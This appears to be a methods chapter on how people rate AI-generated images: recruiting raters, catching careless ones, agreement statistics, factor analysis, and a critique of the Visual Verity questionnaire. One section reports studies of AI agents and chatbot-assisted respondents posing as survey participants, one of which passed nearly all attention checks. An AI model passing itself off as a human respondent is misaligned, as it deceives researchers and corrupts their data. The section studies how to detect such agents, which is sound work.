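The choice of raters depends on what the study claims. A study of what the public will notice needs members of the public as raters, while a study of whether pictures of heart valves are anatomically correct needs cardiologists. Experts are also useful for finding defects, but they may mark down flaws that most viewers never see.

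Malakouti and colleagues needed raters who knew the activities. In Iran, for example, people eating at home may sit at a table or on the floor around a cloth called a sofreh, and a rater from elsewhere might think a picture of the floor meal was wrong. They recruited nationals of each country and asked how well each picture showed the activity "in your country". Each form had only two raters, which is few because people from the same country can disagree about this.

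The entry requirements for crowd workers can change the result. Otani and colleagues ran the same task with four different requirements on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. All the workers were adults, and three workers rated each picture.

| Who could take part | Alpha, fidelity | Alpha, alignment | Median seconds per task | Fidelity of Stable Diffusion | Fidelity of photographs |
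|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with over 5,000 tasks and 99% approval | 0.11 | 0.10 | 12 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| The same, in English-speaking countries | 0.39 | 0.26 | 16 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| The same, after passing a short test | 0.37 | 0.40 | 20 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| Workers with Amazon's "Master" status | 0.53 | 0.44 | 25 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

The gap between photographs and generated pictures doubled, from 0.97 points in the first row to 1.93 in the last, although the pictures and questions stayed the same. The first group also worked fastest and agreed least, so many of its members were probably not looking carefully. Such differences between groups of raters are a good reason not to compare a score of 3.8 in one study with a score of 2.7 in another. Stricter requirements also have drawbacks. The test shrank the pool of workers and slowed data collection, and Amazon's criteria for Master status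 are unclear.

### Catching careless raters

An attention check is a question with an obvious right answer, such as one that asks raters to select a number the instructions just mentioned. Malakouti and colleagues used such checks, repeated some questions to see whether the answers stayed the same, and required raters to explain in writing what was wrong with a picture. When a rater's scores and explanations conflicted, they contacted the rater.

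Repeating some pictures tests whether raters are consistent without using an obvious trick. Liu and colleagues included duplicates in the set, compared each person's two scores and excluded inconsistent raters, which left 47 of the 58 participants. This method doesn't catch someone who gives every picture a 3, because those scores are perfectly consistent. Researchers also have to choose how much inconsistency to allow, and they should set that cut-off before they see which generator it favours.

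Researchers use control pictures, whose answers they decide in advance, to detect careless raters, such as those who always click 3. The safest controls are pictures with an obvious answer. If the answer is debatable, researchers will also exclude attentive people with unusual taste, and the remaining raters will agree with each other more than the public would.

A different approach is to collect more ratings where people disagree. Han and colleagues started with three raters per picture. When the highest and lowest alignment scores differed by two points or more, they collected up to three more ratings and averaged them all. This keeps the dissenting raters' scores and spends the extra money on the pictures whose averages are least certain.

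### Automated and AI-assisted answers

These checks rest on the assumption that careless humans are the main danger. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention-check trials. Other researchers have tried to find out how often this happens in real studies.

In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They flagged 11 to 16 percent of respondents on MTurk as automated and 1 percent or fewer everywhere else. The flagged answers looked more like those of old-fashioned scripts than of language models, and differences between platforms in the quality of human answers mattered several times more than automation. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots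 infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific, where Visual Verity found its raters, funded the study, built the detector it used and employs two of its authors. In a test the detector caught all 125 AI-completed surveys and flagged none of 124 human ones, but Westwood objects that outsiders can't check it. The low figures for platforms other than MTurk are plausible but need independent confirmation.

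Another problem is that some people answer with a chatbot's help. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) surveyed about 50 people on Prolific and about 50 on MTurk about drones. They suspected AI help when someone repeatedly pasted in outside text or admitted using a chatbot, which 8 percent did on Prolific and 83.7 percent did on MTurk.

Xu and Malkin found that only 67.4 percent of suspected AI users passed a simple multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 90.9 percent of the others, although every chatbot they tried got it right. Some of these people may have used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading, and clicking without reading would damage a set of image ratings.

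If a share $f$ of raters click at random, the measured gap between two generators shrinks to $1 - f$ times its true size. With 15 percent clicking at random, a true gap of 0.88 would appear as 0.75. An AI model that processes the images before answering could distort the comparison more, because it might consistently score one generator's style higher.

Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, found that written answers distinguished AI agents from people far better than self-report ratings did. They also warn that free, openly available agents are removing the cost barrier, so today's low estimates of LLM pollution may not last. An image study that collects only clicks should add at least one question that asks raters to give a reason in their own words.

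### Measuring agreement

Suppose three attentive raters score four pictures for photorealism, with these invented results:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Kitchen | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Horse | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Harbour | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3 |

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement within pictures with the disagreement that would arise if the scores had nothing to do with the pictures:

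$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same picture, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the table. For the street picture, the three pairs of raters differ by 0, 3 and 3, so the average squared difference is 6. The average is 2 for each of the other pictures, which makes $D_o = 3$. Over all 66 pairs of scores, $D_e$ is 4.36, so alpha is $1 - 3/4.36 = 0.31$. Squaring the differences treats the steps between options as equal, while other versions of alpha treat the options only as ordered.

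The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences between pictures. Estimating it takes three mean squares:

- pictures: $3 \times (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 4$, from the squared distances of the picture means from 3
- raters: $4 \times (0.25 + 0.25 + 1) / 2 = 3$, from the squared distances of the rater means from 3
- remainder: $(24 - 12 - 6) / 6 = 1$, from what is left of the total squared distance of 24

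The variance due to pictures is then $(4 - 1)/3 = 1$, the variance due to strictness is $(3 - 1)/4 = 0.5$, and the remaining variance is 1. This gives two versions of the ICC:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.5 + 1} = 0.4 \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{1}{1 + 1} = 0.5$$

The consistency version of the ICC ignores rater 3's strictness, so it suits a study in which every rater judges every picture. The agreement version counts strictness as error, so it suits a study in which different people rate different pictures. When a paper reports only "the ICC", readers can't tell which version it used.

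All these coefficients, like the low alphas for side-by-side choices, depend on how varied the pictures are. Otani and colleagues' alpha for fidelity was 0.41 on COCO and 0.13 on DrawBench. They suggest that difficult prompts are harder to judge, but the COCO set also contained real photographs, which scored far above the generated pictures and so widened the range of scores.

### How many raters

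An average can be reliable even when individual raters disagree. The real difference between two pictures stays the same however many people look at them, while independent errors in both directions increasingly cancel out. In the invented example, averaging $k$ raters leaves the picture variance at 1 and divides the other 1.5 by $k$. The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula,

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k - 1)\rho_1}$$

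where $\rho_1$ is the reliability of one rater and $\rho_k$ that of the average of $k$ raters.

| One rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 13 raters | 20 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The first few raters help most. In the middle row, going from 3 to 13 raters raises reliability by 0.23, and the next seven add 0.03. If one rater's reliability is 0.2, reaching 0.9 takes 36 raters. These figures are for the score of a single picture. A generator's score averages over many pictures, so it can be precise with few raters per picture, and after a certain point money is better spent on more prompts.

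The super-resolution dataset of Kukuzei, Borisov and colleagues (2026), in *DISRQAD*, shows how researchers choose the number in practice. Super-resolution programs enlarge small pictures and fill in the missing detail, so no text prompts are involved. The pilot used 50 enlarged pictures, five from each of ten originals, and collected at least 20 ratings of each. The researchers then asked how well averages from fewer ratings reproduced the ranking from the full set:

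| Ratings per picture | Rank correlation with the full set | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.983 | 0.969 to 0.990 |
| 12 | 0.974 | 0.954 to 0.985 |
| 13 | 0.983 | 0.970 to 0.990 |
| 15 | 0.989 | 0.980 to 0.994 |
| 19 | 0.999 | 0.998 to 0.999 |

They settled on a minimum of 13 ratings per picture. The table gives little reason to prefer 13 to 10, and the dip at 12 is probably noise. The three extra ratings per picture add 42,000 ratings across the 14,000 pictures in the final dataset.

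The correlations are probably also inflated, because the smaller sets seem to come from the same 20 ratings. A set of 13 would then make up most of the average it is compared with. With the variances from the invented example, where one rater's reliability is only 0.4, the average of 13 ratings would correlate at 0.98 with the average of the 20 that include them, but at 0.91 with the average of 20 ratings from new people.

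Kukuzei and colleagues state that the pilot measures agreement within those 50 pictures and doesn't establish the precision of each final score. In the pilot, ratings of a picture on its own matched side-by-side choices more closely than ratings made next to the original did, but the researchers say the test was too small to show that rating pictures on their own is better in general. Raters in the final study never saw the originals, so an attractive picture with invented detail could score well.

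The final dataset holds 205,578 ratings from more than 80 people. If the number of raters was just above 80, each gave about 2,500 ratings on average, ten times the cap per person in Otani and colleagues' main study. The scores may therefore reflect tastes that this small group shares but other viewers don't.

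## Testing whether the questions form scales

Averaging five items into a photorealism score makes sense only if all five measure the same thing. If a study also reports an image quality score, the photorealism score adds information only if the two scales measure different things. Researchers test both conditions by checking which answers rise and fall together. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) covers the usual steps for health and social research, from reducing the pool of items to testing dimensionality (how many things the items measure), reliability and validity.

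### From a pool of items to the first correlations

Validation works best when researchers start with more items than they need. *Measuring Machine Companionship* (Banks, 2025) started with 54 statements about people's relationships with AI companions, covering five aspects of companionship. Four expert reviewers looked for redundant, missing or unclear items, and Banks cut the pool to 44 before 467 people answered it. Banks dropped the reverse-worded items at this stage because they weren't true opposites of the others, a problem CQ4M also has. In the answers, the items formed two groups instead of the five Banks had planned.

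Visual Verity started with only five items per construct, so its analysis had few items to spare. Aziz and colleagues first report answers from 200 participants. That is enough by the rules of thumb in *Development and validation of an infectious disease control competency scale*, which are 150 to 200 people when the factors explain more than half of each item's variance, or about ten people per item when the loadings are at least 0.4.

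After the pilot, researchers check how each pair of items correlates. Items from the same scale should correlate clearly with each other, and more strongly than with items from other scales. A useful summary is the corrected item-total correlation, which relates each item to the sum of the other items. The infectious disease study treated values above 0.4 as satisfactory. A negative value often means somebody forgot to recode a reverse-worded item.

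### Two checks before the factor analysis

Factor analysis needs correlations to explain, and Bartlett's test asks whether there are any. It compares the items' correlation matrix $R$ with one in which every item is unrelated to every other. For $n$ rows of data and $p$ items, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = -\left(n - 1 - \frac{2p + 5}{6}\right)\ln|R|$$

where $|R|$ is the determinant of the matrix, which is 1 for unrelated items and shrinks towards 0 as they overlap. Thirteen unrelated items would give a value of about 78. Aziz and colleagues obtained about 2141. The test is very easy to pass, because with 200 rows an average correlation of 0.1 would normally be enough.

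The Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin measure, or KMO, checks whether the correlations come from something that many items share. Two items may correlate only because of some quirk of that pair, such as an unusual word in both. To detect this, the measure uses partial correlations, which are what remains between two items after accounting for all the others:

$$\text{KMO} = \frac{\sum r^2}{\sum r^2 + \sum q^2}$$

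Here $r$ is the ordinary correlation of a pair, $q$ is its partial correlation, and the sums run over all pairs. Visual Verity's KMO was 0.906, which is excellent by convention. But neither check is evidence that the items measure three constructs. If thirteen items measured only a rater's overall liking for a picture and all correlated with each other at 0.6, the KMO would be 0.98.

### Exploratory factor analysis

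Exploratory factor analysis describes each answer as a mixture of a few unobserved factors. With three factors, the model for item $j$ is

$$x_j = \lambda_{j1}F_1 + \lambda_{j2}F_2 + \lambda_{j3}F_3 + e_j$$

where each $\lambda$ is a loading, the strength of the item's tie to a factor, and $e_j$ is whatever the item shares with no other. The software finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlations. It then rotates the factors, which leaves the fit unchanged but makes the pattern easier to read, ideally with each item tied strongly to one factor and weakly to the rest.

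Researchers usually choose the number of factors from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. An eigenvalue is the amount of variance along one dimension of the answers, in units of one item's variance, so the eigenvalues of 13 items add up to 13. The traditional rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, since a factor below that explains less variance than a single item.

Visual Verity's eigenvalues were 7.276, 1.787 and 1.077. If they describe the final thirteen items, the first dimension accounts for 56 percent of the variance, the second for 14 and the third for 8. The third eigenvalue is barely above the cutoff of 1. A stricter method, parallel analysis, compares each eigenvalue with what random numbers produce. For 200 rows of thirteen unrelated items, the third-largest eigenvalue is typically about 1.2, so Visual Verity's third factor would probably fail. This comparison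 is a little harsh, because a strong first factor leaves less variance for the others. But if the third factor does fail, the case for three factors instead of two rests largely on the theory behind the questionnaire.

The published loadings also need careful interpretation. The texture item, PQ4R, has values of 0.872, 0.507 and 0.677 on the three factors. Their squares sum to 1.48, which would exceed the item's total variance if the factors were independent. The values must therefore be correlations between items and factors that are themselves correlated. An item's correlation with a second factor combines its direct relationship to that factor with an indirect one through its main factor.

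A ratio helps to separate the two. For each of the five photorealism items, it is the item's correlation with the quality factor divided by its correlation with the photorealism factor. If the items are related to quality only through photorealism, this ratio equals the correlation between the factors and should be the same for all five.

| Item | Photorealism factor | Quality factor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
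| PQ1R, overall impression | 0.913 | 0.553 | 0.61 |
| PQ2R, plausibility | 0.861 | 0.481 | 0.56 |
| PQ3R, detail | 0.915 | 0.579 | 0.63 |
| PQ4R, texture | 0.872 | 0.677 | 0.78 |
| PQ5R, lighting | 0.799 | 0.636 | 0.80 |

The texture and lighting items are more closely related to image quality than the other photorealism items are. This is plausible, since good light and convincing surfaces also make a picture better to look at. Among the quality items, general satisfaction (IQ3G) is the most closely related to photorealism, at 0.652. Surprisingly, IQ2G, which asks about "vibrant and lifelike" colours, is the least related, at 0.486. Raters may have paid more attention to "vibrant" than to "lifelike".

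### Confirmation on fresh data

An exploratory factor analysis also fits chance patterns in its data, so the structure it finds needs to be tested on new answers. In a confirmatory factor analysis, researchers specify beforehand that each item loads only on its own scale's factor. Photorealism items, for example, load only on photorealism. The software calculates the correlations between items that this model implies, and fit indices measure how far the observed correlations depart from them. Researchers can then compare the model with a rival, such as a single-factor model, on the same data.

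Banks repeated the survey with 249 new people. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, developed a scale of thirteen items, the same length as Visual Verity's, over six studies with 1,341 people. They explored the scale's structure in one study, confirmed it in two more, then tested whether people's scores stayed stable over time. In the last study, people with higher scores were also better at judging whether a chatbot's claims were true, which correlations among questionnaire items could not have shown.

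Aziz and colleagues used camera and DALL-E pictures for the exploratory step and the other generators' pictures for the confirmatory step. They call the second set the "other three" images, which is correct only if the exploratory step used one of the two DALL-E versions. New pictures make the test tougher, because a structure that also fits them isn't peculiar to one generator. But they also change the correlations, so a higher figure in the second step doesn't mean that the scales have improved. Measurement invariance, which means that each item relates to its construct in the same way for every generator, is a separate matter.

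It is unclear whether the exploratory and confirmatory steps used different people. The exploratory step had 200 participants, the confirmatory step had a sample of 300, and the comparison of generators had 350. Separate groups for the first two steps would total 500 people, so either the groups overlap or the researchers recruited more people than they describe. If the groups overlap, some raters' personal habits, such as agreeing readily, affected both steps, which makes the second a weaker confirmation than it appears.

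### Alpha and what a high value means

Cronbach's alpha is the most common index of how consistently a scale's items vary together. *Cronbach’s Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* gives the standardised version,

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1 + (k - 1)\bar r}$$

where $k$ is the number of items and $\bar r$ is their average correlation. A reader who knows alpha and the number of items can turn the formula round:

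$$\bar r = \frac{\alpha}{k - (k - 1)\alpha}$$

Visual Verity's four alignment items had an alpha of 0.952 in the confirmatory step, so their average correlation was about $0.952/(4 - 2.856) = 0.83$. That is high for statements meant to cover different aspects of a construct. *Gamified eco-points and cost salience* cites a recommended range of 0.15 to 0.70 for this average, and *Construct validity and internal consistency of Hall’s Professionalism Scale* cites an upper limit of 0.55. For alpha itself, *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* mentions a recommended maximum of 0.90, because a higher value may mean that the items repeat one question in different words.

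The items' wording fits that diagnosis. A rater who agrees that a picture "perfectly aligns" with its caption will almost certainly agree that it is "a true representation" of it. Two items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of 0.91, so the other two add only 0.04 and take up every rater's time. The choice of pictures probably also raised the correlations. In the exploratory step, the same four items had a lower alpha of 0.925, which implies an average correlation of 0.76. GLIDE's pictures averaged close to 2 on every construct, which would raise all the correlations in any sample that also contained better pictures.

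Scale builders can easily get a high alpha by asking the same question in different words, but this can make the scale less valid. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* argues that scale builders put too much emphasis on internal consistency and often mistake alpha for proof that the items measure a single thing. *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* describes a related conflict between measuring a construct, which calls for items that correlate highly, and predicting an outside result, which calls for items that don't. If an alignment scale is meant to predict which pictures users will throw away, separate items on missing objects, wrong positions and wrong styles may predict this better than four paraphrases of one item, even with a lower alpha.

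### Composite reliability, AVE and omega

Alpha gives the exact reliability only if every item has an equally strong tie to the construct and the items' errors are unrelated. Composite reliability drops the first assumption by using the loadings. For standardised loadings $\lambda_j$ on one factor,

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\left(\sum \lambda_j\right)^2}{\left(\sum \lambda_j\right)^2 + \sum\left(1 - \lambda_j^2\right)} \qquad \text{AVE} = \frac{1}{k}\sum \lambda_j^2$$

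The second quantity, average variance extracted (AVE), is the share of the items' variance that the factor explains. Visual Verity's photorealism loadings in the confirmatory step were 0.909, 0.833, 0.909, 0.884 and 0.888. Their squares add up to 3.92, and dividing by five gives an AVE of 0.78. The loadings add up to 4.423, whose square is 19.56, and the items' unexplained variances add up to 1.08. Composite reliability is therefore $19.56/20.65 = 0.95$.

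| Scale | Items | Alpha | Implied average correlation | Composite reliability | AVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealism | 5 | 0.931 | 0.73 | 0.948 | 0.784 |
| Image quality | 4 | 0.940 | 0.80 | 0.957 | 0.847 |
| Alignment | 4 | 0.952 | 0.83 | 0.965 | 0.874 |

The minimums that Aziz and colleagues set were 0.60 for loadings, 0.70 for reliabilities and 0.50 for AVE, and every scale clears them easily.

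The omega coefficients are also calculated from the loadings. For a scale with one factor, omega total is calculated the same way as composite reliability. Omega hierarchical is more informative when several scales may partly measure the same thing. It is the share of a total score's variance that comes from one general factor common to all the items. A questionnaire can have an omega total of 0.95 and an omega hierarchical of 0.50, which means that half of the variance in its total score does not come from the general factor.

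### The case for and against partial least squares

For the confirmatory step, Aziz and colleagues used partial least squares (PLS) in a program called WarpPLS. In its basic form, PLS builds each construct as a weighted average of its items rather than estimating unobserved factors. It doesn't require normally distributed answers, which five-point items never give, and it produces results in small samples where a conventional model may fail to find a solution. It also suits studies that use the averages themselves, such as comparisons of generators. Aziz and colleagues say they chose PLS because it can assess the scales without a model of how the constructs influence each other, but a conventional confirmatory factor analysis doesn't need one either.

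The main drawback shows up in the published numbers. When a construct is an average of its items, each item correlates with the construct partly because it is a piece of it. For equally correlated items, this makes the AVE come out at

$$\frac{1 + (k - 1)\bar r}{k}$$

Putting the average correlations from the table into the formula gives 0.784, 0.847 and 0.874, which match the published AVEs. In a common factor model, where the factor is separate from the items, the AVEs would be close to the average correlations, at about 0.73, 0.80 and 0.83. These would still pass easily, so the inflation matters little here. But with only four items per scale and an average correlation of 0.35, the formula would give an AVE of 0.51, which passes, when a common factor model would give about 0.35, which fails.

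More seriously, none of the reported results compares the three-scale structure with an alternative. Suppose all thirteen items measured a single impression and correlated at 0.70. Splitting them into the same three groups would still give loadings of about 0.87 or 0.88, alphas above 0.90 and AVEs above 0.75, all of which would pass. With 300 people and thirteen items, a conventional analysis using an estimator for ordered answers could have compared three factors with one. PLS was a reasonable way to describe the scales, but on its own it is weak evidence that there are three.

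### Separation between the scales

The one reported figure that does bear on separation is the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT. It divides the average correlation between items of different scales by the typical correlation within those scales:

$$\text{HTMT}_{AB} = \frac{\bar r_{AB}}{\sqrt{\bar r_A\,\bar r_B}}$$

In the hypothetical case of a single impression, the value would be 1. Aziz and colleagues treat values below 0.90 as good and below 0.85 as best. They report 0.771 for photorealism and image quality, 0.526 for photorealism and alignment, and 0.65 for image quality and alignment. The last value appears in the wrong cell of their table, but the other published statistics are consistent with this reading.

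All three ratios pass, but this only means that no two of the scales are practically the same. The value of 0.771 implies that a photorealism item and a quality item correlated at about 0.59 on average, compared with 0.73 between two photorealism items. The overlap is clearer in the researchers' collinearity figures, which include 2.547 for image quality. This statistic equals $1/(1 - R^2)$, so the other two scores predict 61 percent of the variance in the quality score.

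### A general impression as the rival explanation

Raters may score a picture high or low on every question according to how much they like it, which psychologists call a halo effect. This would produce a dominant first factor and high alphas, with moderate to high correlations between the scales, as in Visual Verity.

A single general factor behind all three constructs could account for the three HTMT ratios. Each ratio would then be the product of two constructs' loadings on that factor, and loadings of 0.79 for photorealism, 0.98 for image quality and 0.67 for alignment reproduce the ratios almost perfectly. With these loadings, image quality is nearly the same thing as the general factor, and omega hierarchical for all thirteen items together would be about 0.83. The good fit doesn't show that a general factor exists, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations.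 If there is one, it may reflect real differences between the pictures, since some are better than others in most respects.

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) gives direct evidence that irrelevant qualities affect how people judge pictures. In the study, 47 people ranked faces in sets of four. They were told that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Some people ranked the faces by fidelity or quality, others by aesthetic preference, and afterwards everyone rated how attractive each face was. When a set's two real photographs were compared, people tended to have given the higher rank to the one they found more attractive, even under the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018). The effect was larger under the aesthetic instruction.

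Better wording can therefore weaken a halo effect without removing it. One weakness of the study is that the researchers assumed the real photographs were about equal in fidelity. Another is that people rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the ranking may have influenced the ratings, as well as attractiveness influencing the ranking. The study also covers only faces, where attractiveness matters more than it would in pictures of objects.

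Raters' beliefs about which qualities belong together may also shape their scores. In *Conceptual trait associations predict impressions of highly variable faces*, participants' beliefs about which personality traits go together predicted how those traits correlated in their ratings of faces, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Similarly, someone who believes that good pictures look real could give a picture similar scores for quality and realism.

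Still, raters report more than a general impression. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) reports a study in which more than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of generated pictures overall and on six attributes. The overall verdict correlated strongly with every attribute except whether the right objects were present. But some attributes, such as aesthetics and style, correlated only weakly with each other, whereas a pure halo effect would have made them correlate strongly too.

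Visual Verity's averages also suggest that raters judged image quality and photorealism separately, because DALL-E 3 and the photographs swap places between the two rankings. If raters had only one overall opinion of each picture, both rankings would have the same order.

### Differences between pictures and differences between raters

In an image study, answers can differ because the pictures differ or because the raters do. Pooling all the answers mixes both kinds of difference into each correlation between questions. This problem doesn't arise in an ordinary personality study, where each person answers once about themselves, so the correlations describe differences between people.

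Here is an invented example in which three raters score four pictures for realism and quality, in that order:

| Picture | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp street | 5, 5 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Blurred kitchen | 5, 3 | 4, 2 | 3, 1 | 4, 2 |
| Crisp cartoon dragon | 3, 5 | 2, 4 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Smeared crowd | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The correlation between the pictures' mean realism and mean quality scores is 0. Within any one picture, the correlation across raters is 1, because rater 1 adds a point to both scores and rater 3 subtracts a point from both. Pooling the twelve pairs of scores gives a correlation of 0.40, which measures neither the relationship across pictures nor the one across raters.

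Suppose the questionnaire also has a second realism item and a second quality item that always get the same answers as the originals. Among the pictures, the four items form two separate scales with eigenvalues of 2 and 2. Among the raters, they form a single scale with an eigenvalue of 4. The pooled data give eigenvalues of 2.8 and 1.2, so one factor dominates and the second is just over the cut-off. The first factor dominates only because one rater is generous and one is strict, but a researcher might conclude that good pictures tend to be good in every respect.

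The mixture can also mislead in the opposite direction, when raters distinguish two qualities but one batch of pictures scores low on both. Across the five sources in Visual Verity, mean photorealism and mean quality correlate at 0.68. Without GLIDE, the correlation across the other four is −0.77. Four points are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the change shows that a single weak generator can produce the entire positive correlation.

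Strauss and Preacher, in *Single-level bifactor models as implicit multilevel factor models without a bifactor structure*, studied this problem by simulating answers from people in groups. One factor produced the differences between groups, and four correlated factors produced the differences within them. A model that ignored the groups tended to overestimate the general factor's loadings, whose true value was 0.8. The average overestimate was 0.25 when the four factors correlated at 0.35, and 0.58 when they correlated at 0.70.

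They found the same pattern in the test results of 8,074 American pupils at 211 schools. Mathematics and science were separate factors among pupils, but the two correlated at 0.99 between schools. In an analysis that ignored the schools, a general factor accounted for 88 percent of the tests' shared variance. In an image study, the images correspond to the schools.

How much the raters matter depends on the task. Hester, Xie and Hehman (2021) analysed 2.6 million ratings of 120 faces on traits such as trustworthiness in *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others*. Differences between raters accounted for 29 percent of the variance, individual reactions to particular faces for 16 percent, and the faces themselves for only 10 percent. The faces were all photographs of people with neutral expressions, so differences between pictures would surely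 account for more of the variance in a set ranging from GLIDE's images to real photographs.

Visual Verity's published figures suggest that its exploratory step mixed differences between raters with differences between pictures. The three eigenvalues put an upper limit on the determinant in Bartlett's formula. Given that limit, the formula can give a value of 2141 only if the data had at most 222 rows, or 267 if all fifteen items were analysed. The 200 participants therefore seem to have contributed one row each, although each presumably judged more than one picture. With one row per person, no later calculation can separate the two kinds of difference.

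### Analysing the two levels separately

Multilevel factor analysis splits the covariances among the items into two parts,

$$\Sigma_{\text{total}} = \Sigma_{\text{between}} + \Sigma_{\text{within}}$$

and fits a factor model to each. If pictures define the groups, the between part describes how pictures differ, and the within part describes how viewers of the same picture differ. A comparison of generators depends on the between part. The closest relative outside image research is a class of students rating one teacher. *Models to Examine the Validity of Cluster-Level Factor Structure Using Individual-Level Data* notes that "engaging teaching" belongs to the teacher whom all the students observe, yet researchers rarely model it that way. Photorealism belongs to the picture in the same sense.

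Two factors can correlate negatively at one level and positively at the other. In *Momentarily narcissistic?*, people answered a short questionnaire repeatedly. Grandiosity and vulnerability correlated at −0.32 across changes within each person and at +0.26 across differences between people. More often, the factors merge at the between level. *Relating Measurement Invariance, Cross-Level Invariance, and Multilevel Reliability* describes very high correlations among between-level factors as common under the usual way of standardising the results. The data may also leave the number of factors unclear. *A Multilevel Factor Analysis of Students’ Evaluations of Teaching* found that one factor and three factors were both plausible.

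Unlike pupils in schools, the groups in a rating study cross, because each picture has many raters and each rater sees several pictures. A full model therefore needs a term for raters as well as one for pictures. A simpler option is to average the answers for each picture and analyse the averages. *Adaptation and psychometric evaluation of the Natural Disasters Picture System (NDPS)* did this with 156 pictures that 73 people had rated. One person's ratings were only moderately reliable, at 0.42 to 0.53, but the reliability of the averages exceeded 0.98. Visual Verity's comparison of generators would allow the same analysis, with 100 pictures and 17 or 18 raters for each. However, different people saw different pictures, so the averages would still partly reflect how strict the raters were.

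Generalizability theory deals with reliability in the same spirit. It divides the variance of the scores into components for pictures, raters, items and their combinations, then calculates how well a score would hold up with other raters or items. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models as raters and recommends the dependability coefficient when the absolute level of a score matters. For pictures whose raters all answer the same $k$ items, a simple version is

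$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \left(\sigma^2_r + \sigma^2_{pr} + \sigma^2_e/k\right)/n}$$

where $\sigma^2_p$ is the variance between pictures, $\sigma^2_r$ comes from raters' strictness, $\sigma^2_{pr}$ from a rater's personal reaction to a picture, halo included, and $\sigma^2_e$ from errors on single items. The number of raters per picture is $n$.

Suppose these components are 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.25. Pooled over pictures and raters, any two items then correlate at 0.80, and five items have an alpha of 0.95. But one rater's average over the five items has a dependability of only 0.38. Alpha is higher because strictness and personal reactions affect all five answers alike, so they count as part of what is being measured. Doubling the number of items would raise the dependability only to 0.39. Adding a second rater instead would raise it to 0.55, and using 17 raters would raise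 it to 0.91.

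## Removing questions after validation

If extra questions add little to a score's dependability, researchers can remove a few without losing much precision. The greater risk is that the remaining questions no longer cover part of the topic. Aziz and colleagues removed two of Visual Verity's fifteen questions after their factor analysis, including the only one about visible flaws.

### Grounds for removing an item

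Five findings commonly lead researchers to drop an item. None of them proves that the item is bad, because each can have several causes.

| Finding | Possible causes | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Low loading on its own factor | Raters misread the item, or it covers a different topic | Ask a few raters to explain their answers |
| Sizeable loading on a second factor | The wording mixes two topics, or the quality affects both | Split the item, or report it separately |
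| Low correlation with the rest of the scale | Nobody recoded a reverse-worded item, or nearly everyone gave the same answer | Check the coding and the spread of answers |
| Very high correlation with another item | The two items are paraphrases | Keep the clearer one |
| Confusing wording | Jargon, negatives or two questions in one | Reword it |

The cut-offs for loadings vary widely. *AI Across Borders* (2025), a study of attitudes to AI in higher education, dropped items with loadings under 0.30. *Measuring Love Toward AI* (2026) set the minimum at 0.50, and *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) set it at 0.55. Any of these limits can be reasonable, but a researcher who picks one after seeing the loadings can keep or remove almost any borderline item.

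Besides applying numerical limits, researchers need to check what the items mean. *Beyond Average Gains* (2026) requires that the items in each factor make sense together and that each factor keep at least three items.

### Diagnose, reword, drop, test again

The first step is to find out why a question performs poorly, because the images are sometimes the cause. When Parthasarathy and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of generated images for artifacts, raters often chose "not relevant" because neither image had any. A question about flaws can perform poorly on a set of clean images, where almost everyone gives the same answer, but work well on a set that includes malformed hands.

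If an item's wording is the problem, researchers can reword it and try it on new raters. They should drop it only if that fails. They should remove one item at a time, because each removal changes the loadings of the others. They should then test the shorter scale on people whose answers they didn't use to decide what to remove.

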